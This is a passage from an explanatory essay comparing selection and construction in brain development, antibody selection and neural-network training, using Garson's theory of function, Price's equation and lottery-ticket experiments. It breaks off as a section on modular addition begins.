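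In this theory, selection acts on neuronal groups, each of hundreds to thousands of tightly connected neurons. Growth, movement and death of cells during development produce a "primary repertoire" of many groups with different internal wiring. Several groups respond to the same stimulus, some better than others. As the animal acts and perceives, synapses strengthen in the groups whose responses suit its behaviour and weaken in others, which produces a secondary repertoire. Groups in different parts of the brain also exchange signals in both directions, a process Edelman calls reentry, so that their responses to one object become linked.

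In Edelman's account, favoured groups undergo "differential amplification", meaning that their synapses get stronger than those of other groups. He says explicitly that groups do not reproduce.

Edelman cites recordings from the visual cortex of cats as evidence that groups exist. While a bar moved across the animal's field of view, neighbouring neurons fired together about 40 times a second, and they stopped doing so when the bar disappeared. When two different objects were in view, two separate patterns appeared. These recordings show that neurons act in groups, but not that those groups were selected over others. Garson knows of no well-documented case of selection among groups, and notes that even Edelman cites evidence about single synapses to support the theory.

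Francis Crick, who had moved from molecular biology to neuroscience, made a related complaint about one of Edelman's computer simulations. The simulation began with a confused mass of connections and ended with distinct groups. Crick thought the change was too great to count as selection of groups, since the groups did not exist at the start, and suggested calling it "group formation". A process can select among things only if they already exist in some recognizable form.

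### Neural construction

In 1949 Donald Hebb described a different way for activity to shape the brain. He proposed that when one neuron repeatedly helps make another fire, a physical change makes it better at doing so. For example, the first neuron's axon endings might grow to cover more of the second. No other connection has to shrink. In the 1990s Purves, and also Steven Quartz and Terrence Sejnowski, argued that the brain develops mainly in this way, by growing circuits as it needs them. This is called neural construction.

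Construction still leaves some synapses to prune, because growth driven by activity sometimes forms the wrong ones. But a synapse that formed because two cells were active together is more likely to be useful than one that formed at random, so there are fewer to eliminate.

Garson separates the two processes with an example of four neurons. Neuron A connects to C, and B connects to D. A and C are often active together, so the synapse between them gets stronger. B and D are not, so theirs gets weaker. Both changes would have happened even if B and D had been in somebody else's brain. The two synapses do not affect each other, so they are not a population, and the difference between them did not arise by selection.

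Even if some neurons form more synapses than others, this growth is still construction rather than selection at the level of synapses. Garson imagines a "gregarious" neuron that forms many synapses and a "reserved" one that forms few. The gregarious neuron may be more likely to survive, in which case there is selection among neurons. But its new synapses don't make its existing ones last longer, just as a friendship doesn't last longer because one of the friends keeps making new friends.

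Garson concludes that neural selection creates new functions, while construction can at best amplify functions that already exist. The reason is that, as with the leaking hose, self-reinforcement is not enough to give something a function. Most synapses that change with activity reinforce themselves, because use strengthens them and stronger synapses are easier to use. If this were enough, the circuits behind an epileptic seizure would have the function of producing seizures.

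This conclusion implies that two synapses can differ in function even if they do the same work and grew stronger through the same pattern of activity. If one had a rival on the same cell that disappeared, and the other had no rival, on Garson's theory only the first has gained a function, though what they do now would not reveal the difference. A defender can reply that the first synapse's activity explains why it is there and its rival is not, while the second had no rival whose absence needs explaining. That is consistent with the rest of the theory, but it makes a synapse's function depend on its neighbours to a degree that few neuroscientists would expect.

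Selection can also happen at one level without happening at the level below. Garson discusses drug addiction, in which drugs cause a large release of dopamine that reinforces drug-taking. Because drug-taking is selected over other behaviours, it has a function by Garson's standard, even if every change in the underlying synapses is a matter of construction. One of its functions is to release dopamine, so the theory does not restrict functions to things that are good for the animal.

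In real brains, trimming and new growth occur together. Antonini and Stryker found that the closed eye's axons had shrunk, and that the open eye's axons were longer and had more branches than in a normal kitten. Wiesel had already inferred from monkeys that both processes must be involved, because closing one eye at about six weeks, when the bands have fully separated, still makes the other eye's bands expand. By then there is no overlap left to trim, so the axons must be growing into new territory.

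Such growth can be part of selection as well as construction. At the neuromuscular junctions, the surviving axon outcompeted its rival by extending its branches over sites the rival had left. To classify a change as selection or construction, we need to know whether it came at another connection's expense. Garson accepts that both processes are well documented and that nobody knows which is more common.

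### Crick's objection

Crick also objected more generally that "almost everybody's theory could be called a theory of synaptic selection". Any account of how the brain is wired has to explain why some synapses get stronger and others weaken or vanish. If selection means only that, the word doesn't distinguish one theory from another.

Garson answers with the four-neuron example, in which the synapses from A to C and from B to D had different fates without undergoing selection. The claim that synapses undergo selection is therefore falsifiable, and experimenters can test it by removing one connection and seeing whether another's fate changes. Turney and Lichtman did this with a laser, and Guillery with a lesion in the retina.

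Fernando, Szathmáry and Husbands (2012), in *Selectionist and evolutionary approaches to brain function*, trace much of the argument to two meanings of "selection". The broader meaning comes from an equation by George Price, a theorist of evolution:

w̄Δz̄ = cov(wᵢ, zᵢ) + E(wᵢΔzᵢ)

Here zᵢ is a trait of item i, such as a synapse's strength, and wᵢ is its fitness, which for a synapse can be 1 if it survives and 0 if not. The average fitness is w̄, and Δz̄ is the change in the average trait. The first term on the right is the covariance of fitness and trait, which is positive if items with more of the trait tend to have higher fitness. The second term is the average effect of changes in the items themselves.

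Suppose four synapses have strengths of 1, 1, 3 and 3, an average of 2. If the two weak ones disappear, the average rises to 3. Average fitness is 0.5, the covariance is 0.5 and the second term is zero, so Δz̄ = 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1, all of it due to selection. If instead all four survive and each grows by 1, the average also rises to 3, but the covariance is zero and the second term is 1, so the change is due entirely to growth.

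But the covariance would be the same if the four synapses were in four different brains. Price wanted an equation that covered every kind of selection, including tuning a radio to a station, so it applies whether or not the items affect one another. Crick was nearly right in Price's sense of selection, since most theories of learning will include some covariance between a synapse's properties and what happens to it. Garson's sense is narrower because it requires the items to affect one another.

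How much narrower depends on the brain. Many computer models use postsynaptic normalization, which keeps the total strength of a neuron's inputs constant. Suppose three inputs have strengths of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and activity raises the first to 0.7. The total is now 1.2, and dividing each strength by 1.2 brings it back to 1, leaving about 0.58, 0.25 and 0.17. The second and third inputs have become weaker only because the first became stronger. If most neurons work like this, much of what looks like construction will involve rivalry. Crick's remark would then be close to the truth because of how neurons work, not because of how anyone defined a word. Garson notes that the biological mechanism behind such a rule is still an open question.

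### Antibodies and the theory of instruction

An antibody is a protein that binds to a particular foreign molecule, its antigen. The human body can make antibodies to an enormous range of antigens, including chemicals that did not exist until chemists made them. It seemed implausible that the body could have a matching antibody ready for each one.

The instruction theory avoided this problem. In Linus Pauling's 1940 version, all antibodies begin as nearly the same flexible chain. An unfolded chain meets an antigen, folds against it and keeps the complementary shape. The body would need no stock of different antibodies, because the antigen determines each one's shape.

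Niels Jerne proposed the reverse in 1955. As Garson explains, Jerne thought that the body makes many different antibodies at random, then makes more of those that happen to fit an antigen when it meets one. Two years later Frank Macfarlane Burnet moved the selection from antibodies to the cells that make them. Each cell makes one kind of antibody and displays it on its surface as a receptor. When an antigen binds to the receptor, the cell multiplies. Its descendants form a clone, so this is called clonal selection.

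Immunologists abandoned the instruction theory because its predictions about cells and proteins were wrong. If an antigen shapes a neutral chain, a cell that meets two antigens should be able to make antibodies to both. Gustav Nossal and Joshua Lederberg immunized rats with two kinds of bacteria and tested cells one at a time, and in 1958 they reported that each cell made antibodies to one kind or the other. In 1964 Edgar Haber completely unfolded antibody fragments and let them refold with no antigen present, and the fragments regained their ability to bind the antigen. An antibody's shape therefore depends on the sequence of its building blocks, which comes from the cell's genes, and not on the antigen.

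That left the question of where so many different genes could come from. In 1976 Nobumichi Hozumi and Susumu Tonegawa found that the relevant DNA is arranged differently in antibody-producing cells and in embryos. Each cell assembles its own antibody genes. The process that follows has four steps:

1. **Recombination.** A developing B cell, the type that makes antibodies, joins DNA segments at random to make the genes for its receptor. For one of the receptor's two kinds of protein chain, a human cell uses one of about 40 segments of the first type, one of 23 of the second and one of 6 of the third, which gives 40 × 23 × 6 = 5,520 combinations. The other chain has about 320, so there are roughly 1.8 million pairs. The cell also adds and removes DNA letters at random where the segments join, and this raises the number of possible receptors into the billions.
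2. **Binding.** Cells whose receptors bind strongly to the body's own molecules mostly die, become inactive or change their receptors. The rest circulate, and when an infection begins, a few of them happen to have receptors that fit the invader.
3. **Multiplication.** Those cells start to divide, usually with the help of another type of immune cell, the helper T cell. At two divisions a day, one cell has about a thousand descendants after five days.
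4. **Mutation and further selection.** Some of the descendants gather in structures called germinal centres, where their receptor genes mutate at about a million times the normal rate. Most mutations make no difference or make the receptor worse. Cells that bind the invader more tightly capture more of it and display the pieces to helper T cells, which are in short supply. The cells that get more help divide more, and many of those that get none die.

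As the fourth step repeats over several weeks, the antibodies bind more and more tightly. Selection is imperfect, and germinal centres also keep many cells whose receptors bind less well.

Under instruction, the right antibody shape first appears in response to the antigen, whereas under selection it appears by chance and the antigen only affects how common it becomes. Edelman applied the same contrast to the brain and rejected "instructionist" accounts of it. Neural construction falls in between. As in instruction, a synapse forms or grows because of the activity it has to suit. But Hebb's rule does not copy a shape from the outside world, and it often acts on existing connections.

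Even on the traditional selected-effects theory, a receptor that has come through this process gains a new function, which is to bind that particular invader. This is because the cells copy their receptor genes, and the copies spread because of what the receptors do. The function is new in each person and disappears when the last cell of the clone dies, since people do not pass their rearranged antibody genes to their children.

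### Copying and keeping

Garson grants that synapses do not reproduce in any obvious sense and are just retained more or less successfully. Fernando and colleagues think the difference between reproducing and being retained is important. They use John Maynard Smith's definition of a unit of evolution, which must multiply, pass on its features to its offspring and sometimes do so imperfectly. Mules do not meet this definition because, though alive, they do not multiply, and fires do not meet it because they multiply without inheriting features from the fires that lit them. B cells in a germinal centre meet all three requirements.

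Edelman's groups fail the first, as Edelman acknowledged. In Changeux's original theory, a surplus of synapses forms and then shrinks, which Fernando and colleagues call "a one-shot game." Repeated rounds of growth and loss bring the theory closer to evolution, but a new synapse in the second round is not the offspring of a survivor from the first. Of the six theories Fernando and colleagues review, only two include anything like real copying. One is Paul Adams's proposal that a synapse replicates when it gets stronger. But the two "copies" usually stay together as one larger synapse, whereas offspring normally separate from their parents and can then vary independently.

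Fernando and colleagues therefore call most of these theories selectionist but not Darwinian. They don't deny that selection without copying is real, but they question how well it can search when there are far too many possibilities to try. For example, there are about 10¹³⁰ possible proteins of 100 amino acids, so no collection could include more than a tiny fraction of them.

Their example of the difference is RNA, a molecule related to DNA. A random collection of RNA molecules 100 units long needs at least 1 billion to 10 billion members, and probably ten times as many, to have an even chance of including one that can do a simple chemical job. In simulations, a population of 10,000 molecules typically reaches its target after about 100 generations of mutation and selection, or at most a million molecules in all. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it illustrates Bourrat's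 point that a useful variant has to multiply before selection can improve it further.

The immune system first selects antibodies that fit roughly from a large random set, then improves them by mutation and copying. Synapses also undergo selection, but mostly without the second step. Neural activity also guides their growth, and the immune system has no equivalent process.

| | Synapses | Antibody-producing cells |
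|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Surplus growth, partly random; later growth guided by activity | Random joining of gene segments, then random mutation |
| Copying or retention | Retention; a surviving axon may spread, but its synapses have no offspring | Copying; successful cells divide and pass on their receptor genes |
| What they compete for | Probably space on the receiving cell or a substance it makes | Pieces of the invader and help from T cells |
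| What the survivor did | Was active when the receiving cell fired | Bound the invader more tightly than its rivals did |

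## Does training keep subnetworks that were already there, or build new ones?

Subnetworks get functions by selection only if they vary before selection acts on them and training keeps some but not others. Any losses are harder to see in ordinary training than in biological selection, because gradient descent changes weights without removing connections. In biology, an axon that loses its place on a muscle fibre withdraws, and a B cell that gets no help from T cells often dies.

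### Two readings of training

Random initialization guarantees some variation, and the supermask experiments show that a large random network contains some subnetworks that work far better than chance.

On the selectionist reading, training uses this variation. In the best-known version, Frankle and Carbin conjecture that gradient descent finds and trains a well-initialized subnetwork. Orseau and colleagues go further, suggesting that gradient descent works largely by pruning. Some AI safety writers worry that if this is right, harmful circuits may also be present from the start, and training would keep any that happened to do well on the training data.

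In the strongest version of this reading, training further strengthens paths that already carry a strong signal. The slope for a weight into a neuron is proportional to the neuron's outgoing weight, and the slope for the outgoing weight is proportional to the neuron's value, so these paths get larger updates. In the ten-weight network, one update raised A's contribution to the output from 0.60 to 0.65, while B's only moved from −0.10 to −0.09. Over thousands of updates, small advantages due to chance could grow until a few circuits produced most of the output.

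The rival view is that gradient descent builds new circuits. Each update moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, and these changes add up to a useful circuit. The initial weights only need to differ from one another and be of a reasonable size, and no part of the network has to work well before training.

If training mainly keeps subnetworks that were already there, we should be able to recognize the useful parts of a trained network at initialization, and the starting values should strongly influence which solution training reaches. If training mainly builds new subnetworks, the useful parts should take shape during training, and other starting values should work about as well.

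### When training settles on a solution

Training involves chance even after initialization, because the examples arrive in random order and the program often alters the images at random. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, call this randomness noise. They measured how much it affects the outcome:

1. Train a network from random weights for k updates.
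2. Make two copies and finish training them with different noise.
3. Mix the two sets of final weights in 30 evenly spaced proportions, from all of one to all of the other, and measure the error of each mixture.
4. Take the highest error along this line and subtract the average error of the two copies.

The result is the error barrier. If W₁ and W₂ are the final weights of the two copies and E is the error,

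barrier = highest value of E(αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂) for α from 0 to 1, minus (E(W₁) + E(W₂)) ÷ 2

If the barrier is below two percentage points, the two copies are linearly mode connected, and the network counts as stable to noise from update k onwards.

A barrier between two networks does not prove that they work differently. In the zero-loss version of the ten-weight network where A's connection to the output has a weight of 1.1, swapping A and B along with all their connections produces a second network that computes exactly the same function. Yet the halfway mixture of the two networks outputs 0.675 and has a loss of 0.106. The absence of a barrier does not prove that two networks work alike either, since the two zero-loss networks that gave 1.52 and 0.92 for the same new input have no barrier between them on the training example. The test is most useful for comparing training runs that share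 a starting point.

Frankle and colleagues applied it to dense networks and to the sparsest subnetworks that could still match them.

| Network | Training needed before the dense network is stable | Training needed before the subnetwork is stable |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet (digits) | None | None |
| ResNet-20 (CIFAR-10) | 3% | 0.8% |
| VGG-16 (CIFAR-10) | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 20% | 5.5% |
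| Inception-v3 (ImageNet) | 16% | 3.5% |

When the two copies of a dense network trained separately from initialization, some mixtures of their final weights did no better than guessing, except in LeNet. The random starting weights therefore do not determine which solution training reaches. A selectionist can answer that a large network contains many good tickets and that noise determines which one training selects. If so, the starting weights explain why a good ticket was available, but not why training selected that particular one.

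Networks become stable long before training ends. When ResNet-20 became stable, its test error was still about 25%, compared with 8.3% at the end, and its weights were closer to their initial values than to their final ones. Two copies trained separately from this point ended up more than half as far apart as the total distance the network covers in training, yet any weighted average of their weights performed about as well as either copy. Early training seems to fix the region where the solution will lie, and most of the change in the weights comes afterwards.

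### Tickets from partly trained networks

These results also help explain why the original method for finding winning tickets fails on larger networks. When Frankle and colleagues pruned ResNet-50 and rewound it to its initial weights, it reached 73.7% accuracy, 2.4 points below the dense network. Subnetworks with random masks reached 73.1%, and subnetworks with the pruned network's mask but new initial weights reached 73.4%, so neither the mask nor the original weights helped much.

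Frankle and colleagues then tried late rewinding, which resets the surviving weights to their values after k updates of dense training rather than to their initial values. Once k was large enough for the subnetworks to be stable, they matched the dense network. Frankle and colleagues call these "matching" subnetworks rather than winning tickets, because their weights are no longer random. The dispute over learning rates fits the same pattern, since the low rates and warmup that had produced winning tickets in ResNet-20 and VGG-16 also made the subnetworks stable from initialization.

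For the larger networks, this evidence favours a mixture of building and keeping, with building first. A small part of ResNet-50 seems to gain the ability to learn alone in the first few percent of training, while all the weights are changing together. The random network may also contain winning tickets that this method can't find, and the theorems about strong tickets guarantee good subnetworks if a random network is wide enough. But these subnetworks would count as kept only if dense training used them.

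The result complicates the first condition, that subnetworks vary before training acts on them. At initialization, the subnetworks of ResNet-50 differ in their weights, but the ones that pruning later keeps have no clear advantage. Garson's theory can accommodate this, because variation only has to come before selection. The immune system, for example, selects among B cells after they have assembled their receptors. Training might likewise build candidate subnetworks in the first few percent of updates and select among them later.

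### Relearning an old solution

Evci, Ioannou and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win*, found that tickets train well alone for a reason other than having starting weights that are good for learning in general. They gradually pruned a dense network during training and called the result the pruning solution. They then made tickets by applying its mask to weights from initialization or early in training, and controls by applying the same mask to fresh random weights. They trained five of each, using a LeNet-5 with 95% of its weights removed and a ResNet-50 with 80% removed.

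| Measure | Ticket | Same mask, fresh weights |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5: distance from the pruning solution before training | 13.6 | 17.5 |
| LeNet-5: digits classified differently from the pruning solution | 0.9% | 2.8% |
| ResNet-50: distance from the pruning solution after training | 39 | 216 |
| ResNet-50: images classified differently from the pruning solution | 9.4% | 20.3% |
| ResNet-50: accuracy | 75.7% | 71.2% |

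The trained tickets had learned nearly the same function as the network they came from. They had no error barrier between them and the pruning solution, while the controls did. Differences in accuracy can't fully explain the gap between the tickets and the controls in how they classified images. Several ResNet-50s that Evci and colleagues pruned from different initializations were as accurate as the tickets but disagreed with the pruning solution on 16.2% of images.

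The tickets were not especially easy to train by other measures either. Evci and colleagues calculated how much each update should reduce the loss, and the tickets did poorly both at the start and early in training. The researchers concluded that tickets succeed by relearning the pruning solution, so their success may come from the pruning method rather than the starting weights.

This evidence does not directly show whether training keeps existing subnetworks in the dense network or builds new ones, but it removes much of the support that winning tickets seemed to give to the first view. A ticket's starting weights are lucky in that they are close to a solution that training had already reached from those same weights. Some of that closeness is inevitable because training started there, whereas a fresh set of random weights has no connection to the solution.

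Paul, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, worked out what information the mask contains. If a mask removes three weights from the ten-weight network, later training is confined to the seven-dimensional slice of the ten-dimensional weight space where those three weights are zero. Most slices of a large network's weight space will miss the low-error region that the last round of training found. They found that, after heavy pruning, a new round of pruning produced a matching subnetwork only if no barrier separated its solution from the previous one. They infer that the mask identifies a slice that passes through the same low-error region.

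Gradient descent still has to return to that region from the rewound weights. To test how precise those weights needed to be, Paul and colleagues moved them in random directions by the same distance as pruning had. Wherever pruning had produced a matching subnetwork, training from the randomly moved weights also led back to the same region. The ticket therefore does not depend on finely tuned weights that survived from the start.

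They also found that retraining between rounds produces new small weights for the next round to remove. A weight removed in the fifth round may not have been small after the first, so the final mask depends partly on the retraining. Overall, their results favour the view that training both selects existing subnetworks and builds new ones, with building playing a large part. Training has to start from a point where it can reach a good region, but the information in the mask comes from the end of training.

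### Signs without sizes

Zhou and colleagues found that tickets did not need their original weight sizes if they kept their original signs. In *Find a Winning Sign* (2025), Oh, Baik and Lee instead took the signs from a trained network. They trained and pruned a network in rounds without rewinding its weights, and kept only the final mask and the sign of each surviving weight. They then applied the mask and signs to a new random network, kept its random weight sizes, and trained it.

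This did not work well at first, because the old signs did not suit a new network's normalization layers, which have adjustable settings that start at default values. Oh and colleagues therefore changed how they trained the original network. At each update they used a random blend of its current normalization settings and the defaults, so the network also learned to perform well with settings closer to the defaults. The table shows the ImageNet accuracy of new random networks with signs from this improved method.

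| Network | Dense network | Weights kept | New sizes, transferred mask and signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.26% | 27% | 74.65% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.26% | 14% | 73.65% |
| MobileNetV2 | 69.42% | 41% | 68.66% |
| MobileNetV2 | 69.42% | 21% | 66.02% |
| MLP-Mixer | 59.57% | 21% | 59.17% |
| MLP-Mixer | 59.57% | 11% | 58.62% |

With moderate pruning, the new networks come within a percentage point of the dense networks' accuracy. This favours the view that training builds subnetworks, because the method works from any random initialization and the useful information comes from a trained network. Oh and colleagues also cite Gadhikar and Burkholz, who found that training without rewinding does well because it learns an effective set of weight signs, which rewinding then loses. If so, some of the signs that matter are not there at initialization.

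A selectionist could still reply that training might start from neurons that have nearly the right pattern of signs by luck. Each random sign has an even chance of being right, so about half of the signs a circuit needs are already in place, and with enough neurons, a few should have nearly the whole pattern. We can't easily check this in ResNet-50, because nobody knows in advance what pattern a given neuron needs, but we can in a network small enough for us to understand its weights.

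### Toy networks with readable circuits

Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, trained small networks to evaluate logical formulas. Each formula has several clauses with four inputs each, and the right answer is yes if all four inputs of at least one clause are on. A neuron whose output counts towards yes can detect a clause by having positive weights for all four of its inputs. A neuron whose output counts against yes tends to develop one positive and three negative weights. They call these patterns codes and each pairing of a neuron with a clause a location. The network mixes its inputs before they reach the neurons, so seeing the codes requires some algebra to undo the mixing.

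Before training, random weights put some locations close to a code, and these differences between locations matter for the task. If only signs counted, one in 16 random patterns of four weights would have the right signs, all positive, and another four in 16 would have just one wrong sign.

In dense networks with 32 neurons, 39% of all locations began with at most one wrong sign, as did 59% of the locations that became codes. So a location that started this close was at least twice as likely to become a code as one that did not. But training also turned some unpromising locations into codes and moved some promising ones further from being codes, mainly on neurons that were already close to codes for many other clauses.

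We can use Price's equation to estimate how much of this is selection. Suppose a location has the trait if it is within one sign of its code, and survives if it ends up as a code. At the start, 39% of all locations have the trait, and at the end all the survivors do, a rise of 61 points. About 20 of those points come from selection, since 59% of the survivors already had the trait at the start. The other 41 come from changes in the survivors themselves. On this estimate, a third of the improvement comes from keeping locations that were already close, and two-thirds from building. The split is rough because it depends on what we count as close, and the 39% and 59% figures use slightly different measures of closeness. It also relies on Price's broad sense of selection, in which the locations need not affect one another.

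In one run, Bebchuk and Shavit also applied the mask from the end of training to the initial weights. The resulting ticket was 85.6% accurate before any retraining and 96.3% accurate after it, compared with 97.8% for the dense network. In a larger comparison, tickets rewound to initialization recovered 53% of the dense network's codes on the same neurons, while a random mask of the same size recovered 20%. Bebchuk and Shavit conclude that a ticket is a scaffold, a set of locations close enough to useful codes for training to complete, rather than a finished circuit already present in the initial weights. This is the clearest evidence that training both keeps existing structure and builds on it, though they confine the claim to small networks that compute logical formulas.

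*Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (Thériault, 2026) presents another toy model. It uses restricted Boltzmann machines, networks that learn which patterns of data are likely. A "teacher" network generates data, and a "student" network with more hidden neurons learns from that data. If the teacher has two hidden neurons and the student has three, two of the student's neurons come to match the teacher's, one each, and the third settles into a pattern unrelated to either. Thériault proposes this as a simple model of the lottery ticket hypothesis.

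The model shows how a network can end up with a useful part and a useless part. But the calculation describes only the end of learning, not the process, and any of the student's neurons could have been the one that differed from the rest. It is therefore not evidence for whether training keeps existing subnetworks or builds new ones. *Modeling Structured Data Learning with Restricted Boltzmann Machines in the Teacher-Student Setting* (2024), the paper behind this part of the thesis, reports that the amount of data the student needs to start learning does not depend on how many hidden neurons it has. In this respect the model does not match the lottery conjecture, which implies that extra neurons help by providing extra tickets.

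### Is a changed subnetwork still the same one?

If training both keeps existing subnetworks and builds new ones, we need to decide when a subnetwork has lasted and when it has been replaced. Axons seem to offer an encouraging comparison. When the weak axons in Turney and Lichtman's experiment took over their junctions, each was still the same axon, because it was part of a living cell that the researchers could follow without knowing what the axon did.

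A subnetwork has no such boundary. Researchers pick it out with a mask, usually after training, and the masks overlap. In the ten-weight network, each weight belongs to 512 of the 1,024 possible subnetworks. We therefore have to choose what has to last for a subnetwork to last, and the choice largely determines the answer:

| What has to last | What happens in ordinary training |
|---|---|
| The connections | Every subnetwork lasts |
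| The exact weights | Almost no subnetwork lasts |
| What the subnetwork does | Some subnetworks may last and others not |

Selection is impossible under the first two options. If only the connections matter, every connection has a fitness of 1 in Price's equation, so the covariance is zero and the whole change in the network counts as growth.

Linear mode connectivity does not give us a more precise test, because a subnetwork isn't necessarily still the same one when no error barrier separates its earlier and later weights. If one subnetwork is the same as a second, and the second is the same as a third, the first must be the same as the third, but linear connection does not always carry over in this way. On ImageNet, Paul and colleagues found no barrier between each matching solution and the next, but found barriers between the earliest and the latest.

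The third option is the most promising, but it needs a causal condition. A circuit lasts if it keeps doing roughly the same thing, and does it later because it did it earlier. In Garson's example, an infant keeps its disposition to cry piercingly even if the nerve connections behind it change. By this standard, a location that starts with one wrong sign and becomes an exact code has lasted and improved. A location that starts close to a code and moves away has been lost, and one that starts far away and becomes a code is new. Training in the toy networks therefore retains some circuits over others.

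Codes that move to a different neuron are harder to classify. Bebchuk and Shavit think training preserves the family of codes for a clause, whichever neurons carry them. That is reasonable for working out what a ticket needs to contain, but it is too lenient a test of whether training keeps a circuit. If a code disappears from one neuron and appears on another, the network still detects the clause, but the first circuit has not lasted. Similarly, a muscle fibre still has a working input after one axon replaces another, but the first axon's connection is gone.

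Most of the evidence on large networks concerns whole solutions, not individual circuits. Frankle and colleagues found that once ResNet-20 was stable, two copies generally remained linearly connected at every later stage of training. We would expect this if circuits last after the early phase, but whole networks could also stay connected while their circuits changed. It therefore remains uncertain whether large networks meet the second condition.

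### Gradient descent as instruction

Even if some circuits last, gradient descent may seem closer to instruction than to selection. The gradient determines which way each weight moves and how far, so the training data seem to shape a network much as the antigen shaped antibodies in Pauling's theory.

The gradient acts on differences that are already there. In the ten-weight network, the output was too low, so training raised the weight from the first input to middle neuron A, whose connection to the output was positive, and lowered the weight from the first input to middle neuron B, whose connection was negative. If A's outgoing weight had started at −0.6, the weights into A would have gone down too. Training develops the different roles that the random starting weights give the neurons. In Pauling's theory, by contrast, the chains started out nearly alike, and the antigen supplied the differences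 between them.

This answers the comparison with Pauling well, but it does not make gradient descent a selection process. The random differences might only break a tie between otherwise identical neurons, rather than be candidates that training accepts or rejects. Hebb's rule also acts on existing differences between synapses, but Garson does not count that as selection when the synapses have no effect on one another.

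Describing gradient descent as choosing the best small step out of all the steps it might take doesn't make it selection, because the other steps never existed and so none of them was lost. Crick's complaint about Edelman's simulation applies here too.

Selection is still possible even though the gradient directs each change. Garson's theory requires some things to outlast others because of what they do, but it does not require variation to be blind or survivors to stay unchanged. The winning axon at a muscle fibre, for example, wins partly by growing. A circuit that grows under the gradient could also be winning a competition, but only if its growth weakens another circuit.

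## Do subnetworks compete with one another?

The third condition for subnetworks to have functions is that they form a population whose members affect one another's prospects by using a common resource. The obvious candidate for that resource is the error that training has not yet removed. In the ten-weight network, every slope was a multiple of the same number, −1, which was twice the difference between the output and the right answer. One update raised the output from 0.5 to 0.553, which changed that number to −0.894. That change alone would make all ten weights move about 11% less at the next update, so how far each weight moves depends partly on how far the others have already moved.

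### Two pathways and one error

Suppose that two pathways lead from an input of 1 to an output whose correct value is also 1. Each pathway multiplies the input by d weights in a row, one per layer. To keep the algebra short, let all the weights in the first pathway equal a₁ and all those in the second equal a₂. The pathways contribute a₁ᵈ and a₂ᵈ to the output, so the remaining error is

e = 1 − a₁ᵈ − a₂ᵈ

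Let the loss be half the squared error, and let gradient descent take such small steps that the weights change smoothly, a limit called gradient flow. Changing one weight affects the output in proportion to the product of the other d − 1 weights in its pathway, so each weight grows at the rate

e × aᵈ⁻¹

Suppose a₁ starts at 0.2 and a₂ at 0.1. If d is 1, both weights grow at the same rate, e, so the gap between them stays at 0.1. They stop growing when they add up to 1, at 0.55 and 0.45. If d is 2, each weight grows in proportion to its size, so a₁ stays twice as large as a₂ and the first pathway contributes four times as much as the second. If d is 3, each weight grows in proportion to the square of its size, so 1/a₁ and 1/a₂ fall at the same rate, and 1/a₂ − 1/a₁ stays at 10 − 5 = 5. By the time a₁ is almost 1, a₂ is only about 1/6, and the second pathway contributes the cube of that, about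 0.005.

| Weights per pathway | What stays constant | Contributions at the start | Contributions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a₁ − a₂ = 0.1 | 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.55 and 0.45 |
| 2 | a₁ ÷ a₂ = 2 | 0.04 and 0.01 | 0.8 and 0.2 |
| 3 | 1/a₂ − 1/a₁ = 5 | 0.008 and 0.001 | 0.995 and 0.005 |

Whether the larger pathway's early lead shrinks, holds or grows therefore depends on the number of layers. Its share of the output falls from 67% to 55% with one layer, stays at 80% with two, and rises from 89% to more than 99% with three.

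Neither pathway shrinks in any of these cases. Even with three layers, the smaller one ends up contributing about five times as much as it did at the start. But if we delete the larger pathway before training, the smaller one grows until it supplies the whole output, though this takes about twice as long as the larger one would have needed. The larger pathway therefore prevents almost all the growth the smaller one could have had. The two compete for error, because each grows only while error remains, and any error one removes is no longer available to the other. Error is an unusual resource because training aims to use it up, but competition can be over something that isn't a substance, as when axons compete for a place on a muscle fibre.

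### Unrelated features and weight decay

The pathways compete because they are doing the same job. Suppose instead that the input has two features, u and v, that the correct output is u + v, and that one pathway carries u and the other v. If each feature has an average square of 1 and the average of u × v is ρ, the error that drives the first pathway is

(1 − c₁) + ρ(1 − c₂)

where c₁ and c₂ are the two pathways' contributions. If the features are unrelated, ρ is zero and the second term disappears. Each pathway then grows exactly as it would if the other did not exist. They are in the position of rocks scattered on a beach, and by Garson's standard they are not a population, even though they belong to one network and one training run.

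If ρ is 0.5, the first pathway starts with a driving error of about 1.5, which drops to about 1 if the second pathway finishes first. The first pathway then grows more slowly but still reaches 1. If ρ is −0.5, the second pathway's growth raises the first's driving error from about 0.5 to about 1, so the first grows faster. One pathway can stop the other from growing only when their features are the same.

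In the model so far, the losing pathway is small but still present. Many training programs also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each update. In the model, this subtracts λa from each weight's growth rate, where λ is a small constant. If each pathway has one weight, the pathways end up equal. If each has two weights, the ratio between the pathways stays the same and both survive. If each has three, the larger pathway settles where growth and decay balance, and the remaining error is too small to sustain the smaller pathway, which shrinks to zero.

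With λ at 0.01, for example, the larger pathway ends up supplying 99% of the correct output. If we delete the larger pathway while the smaller one's weights are still above about 0.01, the error returns and the smaller pathway grows to replace it. The weak axons in Turney and Lichtman's experiment did much the same when the laser destroyed the axons competing with them.

Weight decay does not create competition by itself, because it shrinks each weight independently of the others. A pathway that carries a useless feature gets no error gradient to counteract the decay, so it would fade even without competition. To tell competition from disuse, we have to know whether the pathway would have survived if another pathway had been absent.

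### Frequencies in modular addition

Pathways in real networks share weights and do several jobs at once, so researchers have looked for competition in tasks whose solutions they can break into separate parts. One such task is modular addition, in which sums wrap around as hours do on a clock. On a clock with 59 hours, 40 + 30 is 11. Ding, Guo and colleagues studied how a network that could learn this task in several ways ends up with one in *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (2024).

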